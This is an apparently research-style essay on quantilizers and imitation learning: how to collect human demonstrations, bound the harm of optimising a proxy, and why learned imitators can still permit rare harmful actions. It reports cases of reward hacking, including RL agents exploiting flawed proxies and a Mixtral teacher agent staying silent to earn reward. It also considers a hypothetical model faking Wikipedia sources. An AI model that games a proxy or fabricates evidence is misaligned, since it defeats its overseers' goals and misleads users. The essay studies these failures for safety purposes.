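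Geva and colleagues tested whether the missing writers' questions were simply harder by holding out one prolific writer at a time, then moving 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data. In OpenBookQA and one other dataset, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had mainly lacked exposure to the writer's style. In the third dataset, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, the change was marginal. The study used written sentences and a 2019 model, so the result carries over to shell commands only by analogy. But the same test is easy to run on demonstrations by training a model on everyone except one administrator and measuring how well it predicts what she does.

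Pay also affects who takes part. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between its two trials of AI tools, and believes this changed which developers joined.

Another approach is to ask many people for one decision each instead of a few people for whole sessions. *GAIN* (2026), a test of the decisions language models make when a norm conflicts with a goal, collected 8,400 human decisions this way. Seven different people judged each of 1,200 scenarios. The participants, who were all at least 23 and had work experience, read the same instructions as the models and pressed a button to comply, deviate or escalate the matter. Using seven people per scenario prevents a few people from dominating any scenario, but an act that one person in ten would choose is still missing from all seven answers 48% of the time.

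*GAIN* also used dummy scenarios to filter out people who weren't paying attention. Almost every survey uses a similar filter, which is appropriate for most purposes. But it can exclude administrators who skim instructions, who are also humans in the agent's position and perhaps among the most likely to delete the wrong directory.

### Meeting the machine halfway

Demonstrators can also deliberately change their behaviour. In Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human has to complete the task while trying to pass for the machine, and an evaluator tries to tell the two apart.

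*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains why this helps, using the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the agent can't learn to. The evaluator may adopt the rule that any player who collects a star is human. An agent trying to look human then keeps trying for stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. So the human finds out which behaviour identified them, stops collecting stars, and plays as well as possible without them. The evaluator then looks for another difference, and the process repeats. If this succeeds, the remaining demonstrations show a way of playing that both the human and the agent can manage.

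For this to work, the human has to understand what the evaluator has learned. They could read the coefficients of a simple linear model, but with other models they might learn by trial and error. They may also need an AI's help to look like an AI. In Christiano's example, a player only gives instructions such as "move to point X" and lets software choose the route.

Suppose the administrator working on the server learns that the evaluator can tell her from the agent because she opens log files in a full-screen viewer, which the agent can't operate. She can print the last fifty lines instead, and the demonstration loses little. But the evaluator might also notice that she lists a directory twice before deleting it, which the agent never does. To pass for the agent, she has to stop checking a second time. Her demonstrations then become easier for the agent to copy, but they understate how careful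 people are.

Christiano's argument for safety doesn't depend on demonstrators behaving naturally. The human still chooses every demonstrated action and is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic one, and nothing in the game rewards the agent for results in the outside world. This is a reason to think each demonstrated action is acceptable to the person who took it. But a quantilizer also requires an estimate of how often people take each action, and those frequencies now partly reflect what the evaluator happened to notice. A company could record each administrator before she sees any feedback from the evaluator and use those sessions to estimate frequencies. It could keep the later sessions, in which she has adapted to the feedback, for teaching the agent technique.

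### Relative and absolute validity

Driving researchers have long had to ask whether people behave normally when using artificial controls. They distinguish two standards, which *Beyond Basics* illustrates with drunk driving. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure such as speed if drivers produce the same values in it as on the road. It has relative validity if the values differ but a change in conditions has a similar effect, as when alcohol alters driving in the simulator much as it does on the road.

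Experiments often test whether simulated behaviour represents real behaviour by using a factor with a known effect. In *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving*, sleep deprivation affected people's driving both on the road and in a simulator.

Relative validity is enough for a company that wants to know whether a warning message makes administrators more careful, but a quantilizer also needs the rates themselves to match. Suppose a warning halves unchecked deletions, from 2% to 1% with people's own tools and from 4% to 2% in the agent's shell. The shell has relative validity for the warning's effect because the rate halves in both settings. But even with the warning, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ built on the shell recordings would delete without checking in 20% of cases, compared with 10% for one built on the rate with people's own tools.

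*Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fitting a model to recorded behaviour, the closest equivalent in driving research to estimating $D$. The paper used simulator recordings of eight professional truck drivers and data from trucks in traffic. It explains that simulator data used to tune a model should ideally come from drivers who behave exactly as they would in the same situation on the road, but that no simulator, however sophisticated, achieves this. For example, people are known to judge their speed poorly in simulators.

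Simulators can still have absolute validity for particular measures. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon reviewed 44 studies that compared simulated with real driving in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, and neither in a third. More realistic simulators weren't reliably more valid, so a more lifelike console might not make an administrator's behaviour more natural. Groeger and Murphy's *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* summarises an earlier review of 33 studies, which found absolute validity in only six.

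Even those six need some caution, because studies usually infer absolute validity from the lack of a statistically significant difference, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. If administrators deleted without checking in 2% of sessions with one interface and 1% with another, a researcher would need about 2,300 sessions with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

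In Groeger and Murphy's own experiment, thirty drivers used two simulators, one built around a real car and the other a desktop version with three screens, and also drove on real roads with a professional assessor. Their behaviour in the two simulators largely agreed, but neither simulator predicted their errors on the road well. This may be partly because the simulators measured things like speed and reaction time, while the assessor recorded faults. Even so, finding that administrators behave identically in two versions of an agent's console wouldn't show that they behave that way at work.

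### Testing a set of demonstrations

When the same people do the same tasks with both interfaces, the order should vary and they should repeat each task in each interface. In *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015), sixteen people drove one route twice in a simulator and twice on the real road, sometimes while finding their way with a map or a navigation system. The simulator had relative but not absolute validity. Repeating each drive shows how much a person's behaviour varies when the setting stays the same. If an administrator already picks a different plan half the time in her usual interface, a different plan in the agent's shell is weak evidence that the shell changed her behaviour.

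*DEX-Mouse* (2026), a study of devices for controlling a robot hand, had every participant use three devices, both with the robot hand strapped to their own forearm and with it on a separate robot arm. This design can separate the effect of the device from the effect of distance. The test should also cover several kinds of task. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) found that people pushed buttons better with a virtual-reality controller and turned knobs better with a 3D mouse, so an interface that represents people well on one task may represent them poorly on another.

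*DEX-Mouse* gave participants one practice trial before five recorded ones, which is enough to compare beginners. To measure how the interface affects experienced users, a researcher has to keep running trials until both their times and their choices stop changing. In the invented table, unchecked deletions fall from 4% among newcomers to 2% among trained operators, compared with 1% when they use their own tools. If the same people were measured at every stage, lack of practice would account for two of the newcomers' three extra percentage points. The remaining point would be due to the shell or to having nobody to ask.

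Ordinary sessions may contain few chances to do harm, so a test needs planted hazards. Groeger and Murphy had a simulated pedestrian step into the road six times per drive, two or four seconds ahead of the car. If the driver reacted too late, the pedestrian leapt aside. People start to expect repeated hazards, and a driver who sees the pedestrian leap clear may also conclude that mistakes don't matter. A researcher who hides data that exists nowhere else on the server should therefore put it on just a few of many disks, and the administrators shouldn't learn the outcome until the end.

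The effect of stakes is the hardest to isolate. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) cites research in which some drivers were more aggressive in simulators because nobody could get hurt. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, truckers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times on the road. They may have been more careless in the simulator, but poor steering feel or a distorted sense of speed would produce the same difference.

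A company can vary the stakes without deceiving anyone. It could copy each disk before real maintenance, record consenting administrators doing the work, and then record other administrators doing the same maintenance on what they know are copies. Because both groups would use the same shell and files, a consistent difference in their behaviour would suggest that the stakes matter. The live recordings still wouldn't be perfectly natural, because people who know they are in a study may behave differently.

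### Acts too rare to observe

None of these tests reveals much about acts that people commit once in several thousand sessions. Imagine a company with as many demonstrations as WebGPT, 6,209, and no deleted backups in any of them. (This is hypothetical. WebGPT's contractors only browsed the web, and Nakano and colleagues don't report a count of harmful acts.) If each session independently has a probability $p$ of a deletion, a clean record has probability $(1-p)^{6209}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least one time in twenty satisfies

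$$(1-p)^{6209}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/6209}\approx 0.00048.$$

At 95% confidence, administrators might still delete the backups in 0.048% of sessions. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ that ranks this plan first could raise the rate a hundredfold, to 4.8%.

A simple table of recorded frequencies would give the deletion a probability of zero, so the quantilizer would never choose it. But companies train models on demonstrations to handle situations that aren't in the record, and such a model assigns some probability to unrecorded acts. If it estimated the true human rate perfectly, the agent would delete the backups in up to 4.8% of sessions, and the company would find no sign of this risk in the record.

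More demonstrations help slowly. The required number is about $3/p$, so the strictness of the quantilizer largely determines the cost:

| $q$ | Highest deletion rate after 6,209 clean demonstrations | Clean demonstrations needed to keep it below 1% | Working time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48% | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| 0.01 | 4.8% | 30,000 | 7,500 hours |
| 0.001 | 48% | 300,000 | 75,000 hours |

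The calculation assumes independent demonstrations, but a hundred sessions by one careful person aren't independent and mostly show that she is careful. Suppose most administrators never delete the backups, but a careless minority deletes them in 1% of its sessions. The company doesn't know how large this minority is and may have hired none of them by chance. The next table gives the highest average deletion rate among administrators in general that is consistent with a record of no deletions, at the same confidence level.

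| Who made the 6,209 demonstrations | Highest rate among administrators | Rate for a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6,209 people, one each | 0.048% | 4.8% |
| 56 people, in equal shares | 0.078% | 7.8% |
| 56 people, five of whom made half | 0.10% | 10% |

The five most prolific people make the problem worse because their later sessions add almost no new information. After 600 clean sessions, a company can be nearly certain that someone isn't careless, and it would learn more by hiring somebody new. The other 51 people have only about 60 sessions each, and a careless person would more often than not delete nothing in that many.

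If the careless minority deleted the backups in 10% of sessions instead, 60 sessions would almost always expose them, and it would no longer matter who made the most demonstrations. But the company would still have observed only 56 people, so up to 5.2% of administrators could be careless. At that limit, the average deletion rate would be 0.52%, and the quantilizer would delete the backups 52% of the time. A paid trial makes this harder to judge, since it may have turned away careless applicants. The record would then be evidence about the people who passed, but only weak evidence about administrators in general.

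In many sessions, people also have no temptation to delete the backups. If only one disk in twenty is full enough to make deleting them attractive, the 6,209 demonstrations contain about 310 real opportunities. Even if nobody deleted the backups and every session came from a different person, the true rate of deletion on those disks could still be nearly 1%. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could then delete the backups there almost every time.

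## What does a quantilizer do with the distortions?

For a given $q$, the bound on a quantilizer's expected harm depends only on how much harm the actions in the base distribution $D$ do on average, so a distortion that makes the recordings less like ordinary human behaviour can make the quantilizer safer. Suppose an agent's console makes it tedious to delete whole directories. Administrators then do small clean-ups that they would never do with their own tools, and 1 in 1,000 of them deletes the backups, instead of 1 in 100. If losing the backups counts as a harm of 100, the expected harm in the recordings falls from 1 to 0.1, and the bound at $q=0.1$ falls from 10 to 1.

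The theorem doesn't assume that $D$ comes from people. The bound would still hold if an engineer took $D$ from a script that only empties package caches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for a base that is a uniform distribution over a set of policies. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if a soft constraint keeps the agent close enough to the base, there is always some proxy that lets it improve on present performance, however little information the proxy contains.

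Human behaviour is a better base than the script because it includes many more useful actions, and because companies already know roughly how much harm it does. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a quantilizer is called for when it is easy to specify a policy known to be safe, but hard to say anything about the cost except that it is never negative. If people behave differently at the agent's console, the bound still holds, but the company no longer knows whether $E_D[c]$ is small.

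Average harm can also look low because benefits hide it. Carey proves a more general guarantee for scores that may overlook benefits of up to $c$ as well as harms:

$$E_Q[U^*]\;\ge\;E_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

Here $U^*$ is true performance, $U$ is the proxy utility and $k$ is an upper bound on the demonstrations' average loss from things the score leaves out. Suppose 99% of administrators do something useful that the score ignores, which gains 1, and the other 1% delete the backups, which loses 100. Their average loss is only $100\times0.01-1\times0.99=0.01$. If a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ ranks deletion highest, it deletes the backups 10% of the time, and its average loss is $100\times0.1-1\times0.9=9.1$. This is exactly what the formula allows. A company that wants to know whether its demonstrations are safe to quantilize therefore has to add up the harm in them without subtracting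 the good.

### Slips and lost skill

Suppose administrators' intended actions cause an expected harm of 0.01 per session, and a slip causes a harm of 100 in 1 session in 1,000. The slips add $0.001\times100=0.1$, so the record's expected harm is 0.11. At $q=0.1$, the bound is 1.1 with the slips and 0.1 without them.

Whether the quantilizer comes anywhere near 1.1 depends on how the proxy utility ranks the slips:

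| Where the slips rank | Sessions with a slip under $q=0.1$ | Harm from slips | Greatest total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Evenly spread | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Below the cut | none | 0 | 0.1 |

On the server, a quantilizer that scores plans by gigabytes freed would discard most of the harmless slips and keep the harmful ones. A mistyped path that matches nothing produces an error message and frees no space, so it ranks at the bottom, while a stray space before an asterisk frees a lot of space and ranks near the top. If a robot gets points only for glasses that reach the shelf, the quantilizer could instead discard the harmful slips, since dropping a glass earns nothing.

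A company could find out how slips score by computing the score of every session in which the demonstrator marked one, but 6,000 sessions would contain only about six of these slips. It would learn more by making typical slips on purpose, on a disposable copy of the disk, and scoring them.

Lost skill mainly makes the agent less useful. Suppose people succeed at a task 60% of the time with their own tools and 2% of the time through the agent's interface, which was the success rate of three novices who moved fragile chips with a robot and virtual-reality controllers. A quantilizer can make success at most $1/q$ times as likely, so at $q=0.1$ it succeeds at most 20% of the time. It reaches 20% only if the score ranks every success above every failure. The company can raise this ceiling by lowering $q$, but it then has to accept a weaker guarantee:

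| $q$ | Highest success rate, own tools | Highest success rate, agent's interface | Most that expected harm can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 1× |
| 0.5 | 100% | 4% | 2× |
| 0.1 | 100% | 20% | 10× |
| 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 50× |

Developers often discard failed attempts before training. If 2% of attempts succeed, keeping only those multiplies the probability of each by 50, as a quantilizer with $q=0.02$ would. If the agent then quantilizes the remaining demonstrations with $q=0.1$, an action can become $50\times10=500$ times as likely as it was among the people. When people use their own tools and succeed 60% of the time, the same two steps give a factor of about 17. The bound of ten still applies relative to the filtered record, so the company has to measure harm in that record. Someone who forces a chip into place may succeed more often and also damage the tray, and such people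 will be over-represented among the successes.

### From the recording to the live server

The harm $c(a)$ in the theorem is the harm an action does when the agent takes it. Suppose administrators skip the safety copy in 40% of sessions on a disposable duplicate, where skipping it does no harm, but each skip would cause an expected harm of 0.5 on the live server. The right value of $E_D[c]$ is then $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, and the bound at $q=0.1$ is 2. A company that counted only the damage in its recordings would calculate zero for both the expected harm and the bound. Recordings also understate the harm if people delete a directory only after a colleague has confirmed a backup, but the agent deletes it without knowing whether a backup exists.

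*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) points out that safe demonstrations may be unsafe for a robot to copy if its shape, motors or dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. It also gives the example of a human driver who sometimes speeds or drifts out of lane, whom nobody would want a machine to copy exactly. Its method trains the imitator under explicit safety constraints. This works for dangers that someone can write a constraint for, such as a speed limit, but the main attraction of a quantilizer is that it also limits harms nobody wrote down.

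A company could instead collect some of its demonstrations while the agent is at work. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano sketches a system that normally carries out the agent's chosen action but sometimes pauses first, either at random or when another system suspects an error. A human overseer then studies the situation, without seeing the agent's choice, and says what they would do. Christiano wants to train an imitator, but these pauses would also produce demonstrations with real files and real consequences. To estimate $D$, the company should use only the demonstrations from random pauses, because the others over-represent situations that looked suspicious.

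Kosoy proposes a version in which the base is the user's own policy and the agent ranks plans by how likely the user will later think success is. An agent could score well on this by manipulating the user's judgement. If the user's own policy corrupts that judgement with probability $\epsilon$, the quantilizer does so with probability at most $\epsilon/q$, which is 2% for $\epsilon=0.001$ and $q=0.05$. The agent bounds $\epsilon$ by the user's own estimate of how likely things are to go wrong in the short term. So if the base comes from console sessions, users have to estimate how often they would go wrong at the console, but most of them will know much more about how often they go wrong in ordinary work. Kosoy accepts, for the sake of safety, that this agent can do only what the user might do.

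### Single commands or whole sessions

All the bounds so far are for a quantilizer that chooses a whole session at once, because if it chooses each command separately, the factor of $1/q$ can multiply with every command. Suppose a harmful plan takes four commands, and 1 administrator in 10 would type each next command. Administrators then complete the plan in 1 session in 10,000. A quantilizer that chooses whole sessions with $q=0.1$ completes it in at most 1 session in 1,000. A quantilizer that chooses each command with $q=0.1$, and ranks the harmful command first each time, always completes it.

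The size of the interface's actions therefore matters. To keep the total factor at ten over $n$ separate choices, each choice needs $q_{\text{step}}=0.1^{1/n}$. For a session of 20 shell commands, this is 0.89. For a robot that acts 15 times a second for two minutes, it is 0.9987, so the robot can discard only about 0.13% of the probability at each step and does little more than imitate. Merging several small actions into one command reduces $n$, but it also hides what people looked at between those actions.

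Experiments with a related method also favour looking at behaviour as a whole. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) trains agents on flawed scores while penalising them for moving away from a base policy. It tests one penalty that compares action probabilities at each step and another that compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In all the test environments, agents did better on the true goal, which they never saw, with the occupancy penalty. The step-by-step penalty was hard to tune in some environments because a setting that stopped the agent from exploiting the score could also stop it from improving on the base policy.

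The version that the paper recommends measures distance by the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,D)=\sum_a\frac{Q(a)^2}{D(a)}-1.$$

A quantilizer keeps $Q(a)/D(a)$ at or below $1/q$ for every action, so its $\chi^2$ divergence from $D$ is at most $1/q-1$, or 9 at $q=0.1$. Quantilizing is therefore closely related to limiting $\chi^2$ divergence, but a small average divergence still allows a few rare actions to become much more likely than they could under a quantilizer.

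The quality of the proxy in this method depends on the base policy too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the earlier work, explains that the method assumes a correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward among the things the base policy does. The strength of the penalty is

$$\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the proxy reward. If harmful slips through a new console lower $r$ from 0.9 to 0.5 and $\sigma$ stays the same, the right penalty doubles, from $0.44\sigma$ to $0.87\sigma$. A developer who measured $r$ on people's ordinary work and then used console recordings as the base would set the penalty much too low.

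Choosing whole sessions doesn't remove compounding completely, because some harms take more than one session. For example, one administrator might delete the original of a file on Monday and another might delete the backup on Tuesday. Either deletion alone is harmless, but together they lose the file. Suppose each happens independently in 1% of sessions. People then lose the file 1 time in 10,000. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that ranks both deletions first makes each one 10 times as often, so it loses the file 1 time in 100.

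Choosing among whole sessions is also hard on a live server. The agent can't run many sessions and keep one that scores well, because a directory deleted in one session is gone for the next. It needs a copy of the disk to practise on or an accurate model of what its commands will do.

### Quantilizing human play

Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simple simulated tasks in 2019. By today's standards the agents are tiny, but the experiments are very close to the subject, because people produced much of the data by pressing keys that stood for the agent's own actions. Each task has a true score and a flawed proxy:

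| Task | True score | Proxy the agent received | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Fewer steps to the finish | How far right the car is | 901 |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop forward | Time upright plus distance | Average forward lean at the ankle | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Game score | 380 |

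The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand, and the pinball games came from an existing collection of people playing Atari games. For Hopper, Carey and a student volunteer recorded all the demonstrations in about four hours, so each took less than four seconds. (The paper credits 1,462 to one and 2,273 to the other, which leaves 100 unaccounted for.)

The Hopper's three joints accept any force within a range, which is awkward to control by hand. Carey gave the players six keys, two per joint. At every step a player could push each joint one way, the other way or not at all, which makes $3^3=27$ possible combinations. The instructions suggested using mainly the foot keys and watching a video of a trained AI at the task before playing. This advice was reasonable, since nobody has a natural way of hopping by keyboard, but it means the demonstrations come from two people who had already seen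 how a machine hops.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a small neural network to imitate the top fraction $q$. For comparison, Carey also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner to maximise the proxy. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learners scored well on the proxy and badly on the true goal. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the Hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers. In the human Hopper data, leaning forward had correlated with hopping well.

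The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true score in every task, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger $q$ were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" describes the comparison with maximisers better than the comparison with imitation.

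The theory didn't predict where quantilizing would help. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because in that game the part of the true score that the proxy left out could never be positive. Quantilizing helped most in Hopper, where the guarantee didn't apply. Carey names two sources of error that the theorem ignores. The quantilizer has only a sample from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the distribution it is supposed to learn.

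Both errors could easily be large here. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Four games is very little data for an image-based network to learn pinball from.

The Hopper's learned controller also produced actions outside the players' action space. Separate networks predicted the push for each joint, and the robot used the expected value. If players push a joint forward in 70% of cases and leave it alone in the rest, the robot pushes with 0.7 of the force, which no key produces. If half push forward and half push back, the robot doesn't push at all. The players' controls fitted the agent exactly, but averaging produced actions that have zero probability in their record. Carey's theorem doesn't cover those actions. Sampling one of the three pushes for each joint would at least have kept to the players' keys, though it might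 still have combined them in ways that no player had.

The study didn't test other controls, so it doesn't show how much the six keys affected the result. Someone could repeat it with a joystick for each joint and compare the true scores of both the players and the quantilizers with those from the original study.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

OpenAI's WebGPT project used a method much like quantilization on a larger scale. Nakano and colleagues first cloned their contractors' browsing. They then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used its prediction as a score. For each question, the cloned model browsed and answered 64 times, and the system kept the answer with the highest score.

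This "best-of-$n$" method has the same kind of bound as a quantilizer. The system can choose an answer only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its probability in a single sample:

$$P(\text{choose } a)\;\le\;1-(1-D(a))^n\;\le\;n\,D(a).$$

With $n=64$, no answer becomes more than 64 times as likely as it is under the cloned model. A quantilizer with $q=1/64$ has the same limit.

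People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the plain cloned model's in 68% of comparisons, and to the demonstrators' own answers in 56%. Nakano and colleagues think imitation alone would not normally get past 50% against the demonstrators, though a model might do so by making fewer random errors than people. When the model was trained by reinforcement learning with the same score, people preferred its answers to the plain model's in only 58% of comparisons. The team suggests several reasons why best-of-64 did better, including that 64 attempts let the system visit more websites and choose with hindsight.

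The score was still a proxy. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that the people judging the answers will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. Such answers count as successes in the 56% preference rate.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this kind of selection probably gains little, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and because the sampling takes a lot of computation. The WebGPT result shows a real gain in preference for 64 times the work. It can't show whether the danger grew in proportion, because the model could do very little harm through the browser.

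Nakano and colleagues suggest that a model with a less restricted browser, one that let it fill in forms, might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source and then cite it. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior once the model had stumbled on it, even if no demonstrator had ever done it. Best-of-64 limits how much more frequent the behavior can become. If the cloned model fakes a source in one session in a million, best-of-64 picks such a session at most 64 times in a million, whereas reinforcement learning can keep strengthening the behavior until the model fakes sources all the time.

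But the edit would happen during browsing, before the system compares the answers. The cloned model runs 64 sessions for every question, so the expected number of false edits to Wikipedia would be 64 times that of a single session, even if the system never chose an answer that relied on one. Best-of-$n$ always multiplies the expected harm done during the sessions by $n$, however sensible the score is. WebGPT avoided this because its agent could only search and follow existing links. A clean-up agent that tried 64 plans on the live disk would do serious damage, because the deletions in every plan would take effect.

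### Solving it another way

Sometimes the person demonstrates the task perfectly, in the agent's own format, and the agent still can't do the task the person's way. In Taylor's example from *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them as the person does. When it imitates the person as well as it can, it learns a distribution over ways of filling in the grid that usually fails to solve the puzzle.

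A quantilizer based on the learned distribution usually fails too. If the imitation solves 1 puzzle in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ solves at most 1 in 1,000. To solve every puzzle, it needs $q=0.0001$, which can make an unlisted harm 10,000 times as likely. Better controls and more practice help demonstrators who succeed only 2% of the time through an awkward interface, but they wouldn't help here because Taylor's demonstrators already solve every puzzle.

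Taylor considers loosening the constraint instead. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures of how far a distribution $P$ is from a base $D$, with a parameter $\alpha$:

$$R_\alpha(P\,\|\,D)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\sum_a P(a)^\alpha\,D(a)^{1-\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(a)/D(a)$, which a quantilizer caps at $1/q$. At $\alpha=2$ it is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(P/D)$ over the actions the agent takes. With a smaller $\alpha$, the AI can put much more weight on a few solutions that are very unlikely under the base distribution, so it can solve the puzzle. But there is then little guarantee that it solves the puzzle in a human way, which was the reason for using demonstrations.

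Christiano's block-stacking robot has the same difficulty with its body instead of its reasoning. It imitates a person best by knocking the pile over every time. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers going back to maximisation as a way to imitate. The robot could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Both would favour a slow, successful stack, but they would also bring back an imperfect score that the agent maximises without limit. Christiano would like to avoid some of the problems that causes.

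Taylor suggests that something like Christiano's "meeting halfway" may be necessary, in which the person looks for a method that both they and the agent can use. For Sudoku, the person could write down the possible digits for each cell and eliminate them one at a time, if the agent can follow that procedure. This would be slower and less natural than the person's usual method, but it would make a better base distribution, provided it does no more harm.

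### When the model can't rule an action out

When a quantilizer samples from a learned model of the demonstrators, the bound applies relative to the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a learned imitator may not keep an agent close to the people being imitated.

Part of the problem is that behaviour cloning heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly penalises it for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose administrators never delete the backups, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000 per session. The KL divergence of the people from the model is only $-\ln 0.999\approx0.001$, while the divergence of the model from the people is infinite. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ that samples from this model may delete the backups in 10% of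 sessions, even though every demonstration was clean and the model fits them almost perfectly.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this becomes serious in new situations, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave, with more weight for shorter programs. For any hypothesis $\nu$ that fits the record, there is another, $\nu'$, that is identical until some event $E$ first happens and maximises the agent's score after that. For example, $E$ might be the first clean-up after the company changes the server's operating system. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of data from before then can change their relative weights.

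The program for $\nu'$ is longer by $\Delta$ bits, the length needed to describe the score, the event and a search for high-scoring plans. The imitator therefore gives $\nu'$ at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. With an unrealistically small $\Delta$ of 10 bits, the imitator would assign a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 to people maximising the score after the change. The proof covers agents with a limit on their KL divergence from the imitator, which includes quantilizers because their divergence is at most $\ln(1/q)$. With $q=0.001$ or less, a quantilizer could nearly always choose plans that the imitator had only failed to rule out.

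More data helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student in a conversation, and the agent played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for positive feeling in the student's replies, and its KL divergence from another copy of Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) over the whole conversation. A quantilizer with $q=e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, has the same 10-nat limit.

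The agent learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The first few silences were unlikely under Mixtral and used up much of the allowance. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of it. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more rewards. GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model's conversations better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

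Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the share of silent replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, so limiting the average divergence per word would have been falsely reassuring. This is another reason to set limits for whole sessions. The result was bad rather than catastrophic, and the team acknowledges that these models are too weak to test the full theory. In particular, silence is simple regardless of how well it scores, so the experiment doesn't confirm that high-scoring plans in general are simple.

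Cohen and Hutter, who both worked on that paper, argue that plain imitation is probably safe, because an imitator that took control of humanity would be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one. The two positions are compatible. A model's small errors matter little when it samples from its predictions, since an error it gives a 1 in 1,000 probability then happens 1 time in 1,000. They matter much more when an optimiser searches the predictions for whatever scores best.

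Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Whatever probability is left over becomes the chance of asking a person. In an invented example with three models:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.50 |
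| Empty the package cache | 0.400 | 0.499 | 0.440 | 0.40 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Ask a person | – | – | – | 0.10 |

If the true description of the demonstrators is in the set, the cautious imitator never overestimates how likely they are to do something. With suitable settings, the true description stays in the set with high probability. If a quantilizer gave each action at most $1/q$ times its cautious probability, and otherwise asked for help, the original bound would then hold relative to the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues prove their result for KL limits, but a short argument extends it to quantilizers.

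Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A handful of separately trained models could stand in for the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same thing. The agent also needs a person to ask, although the theory shows that its requests become rare over time. That person would answer on the live server, where mistakes have real consequences, and if they have to use the agent's interface, their answers will also include the slips and workarounds it causes.
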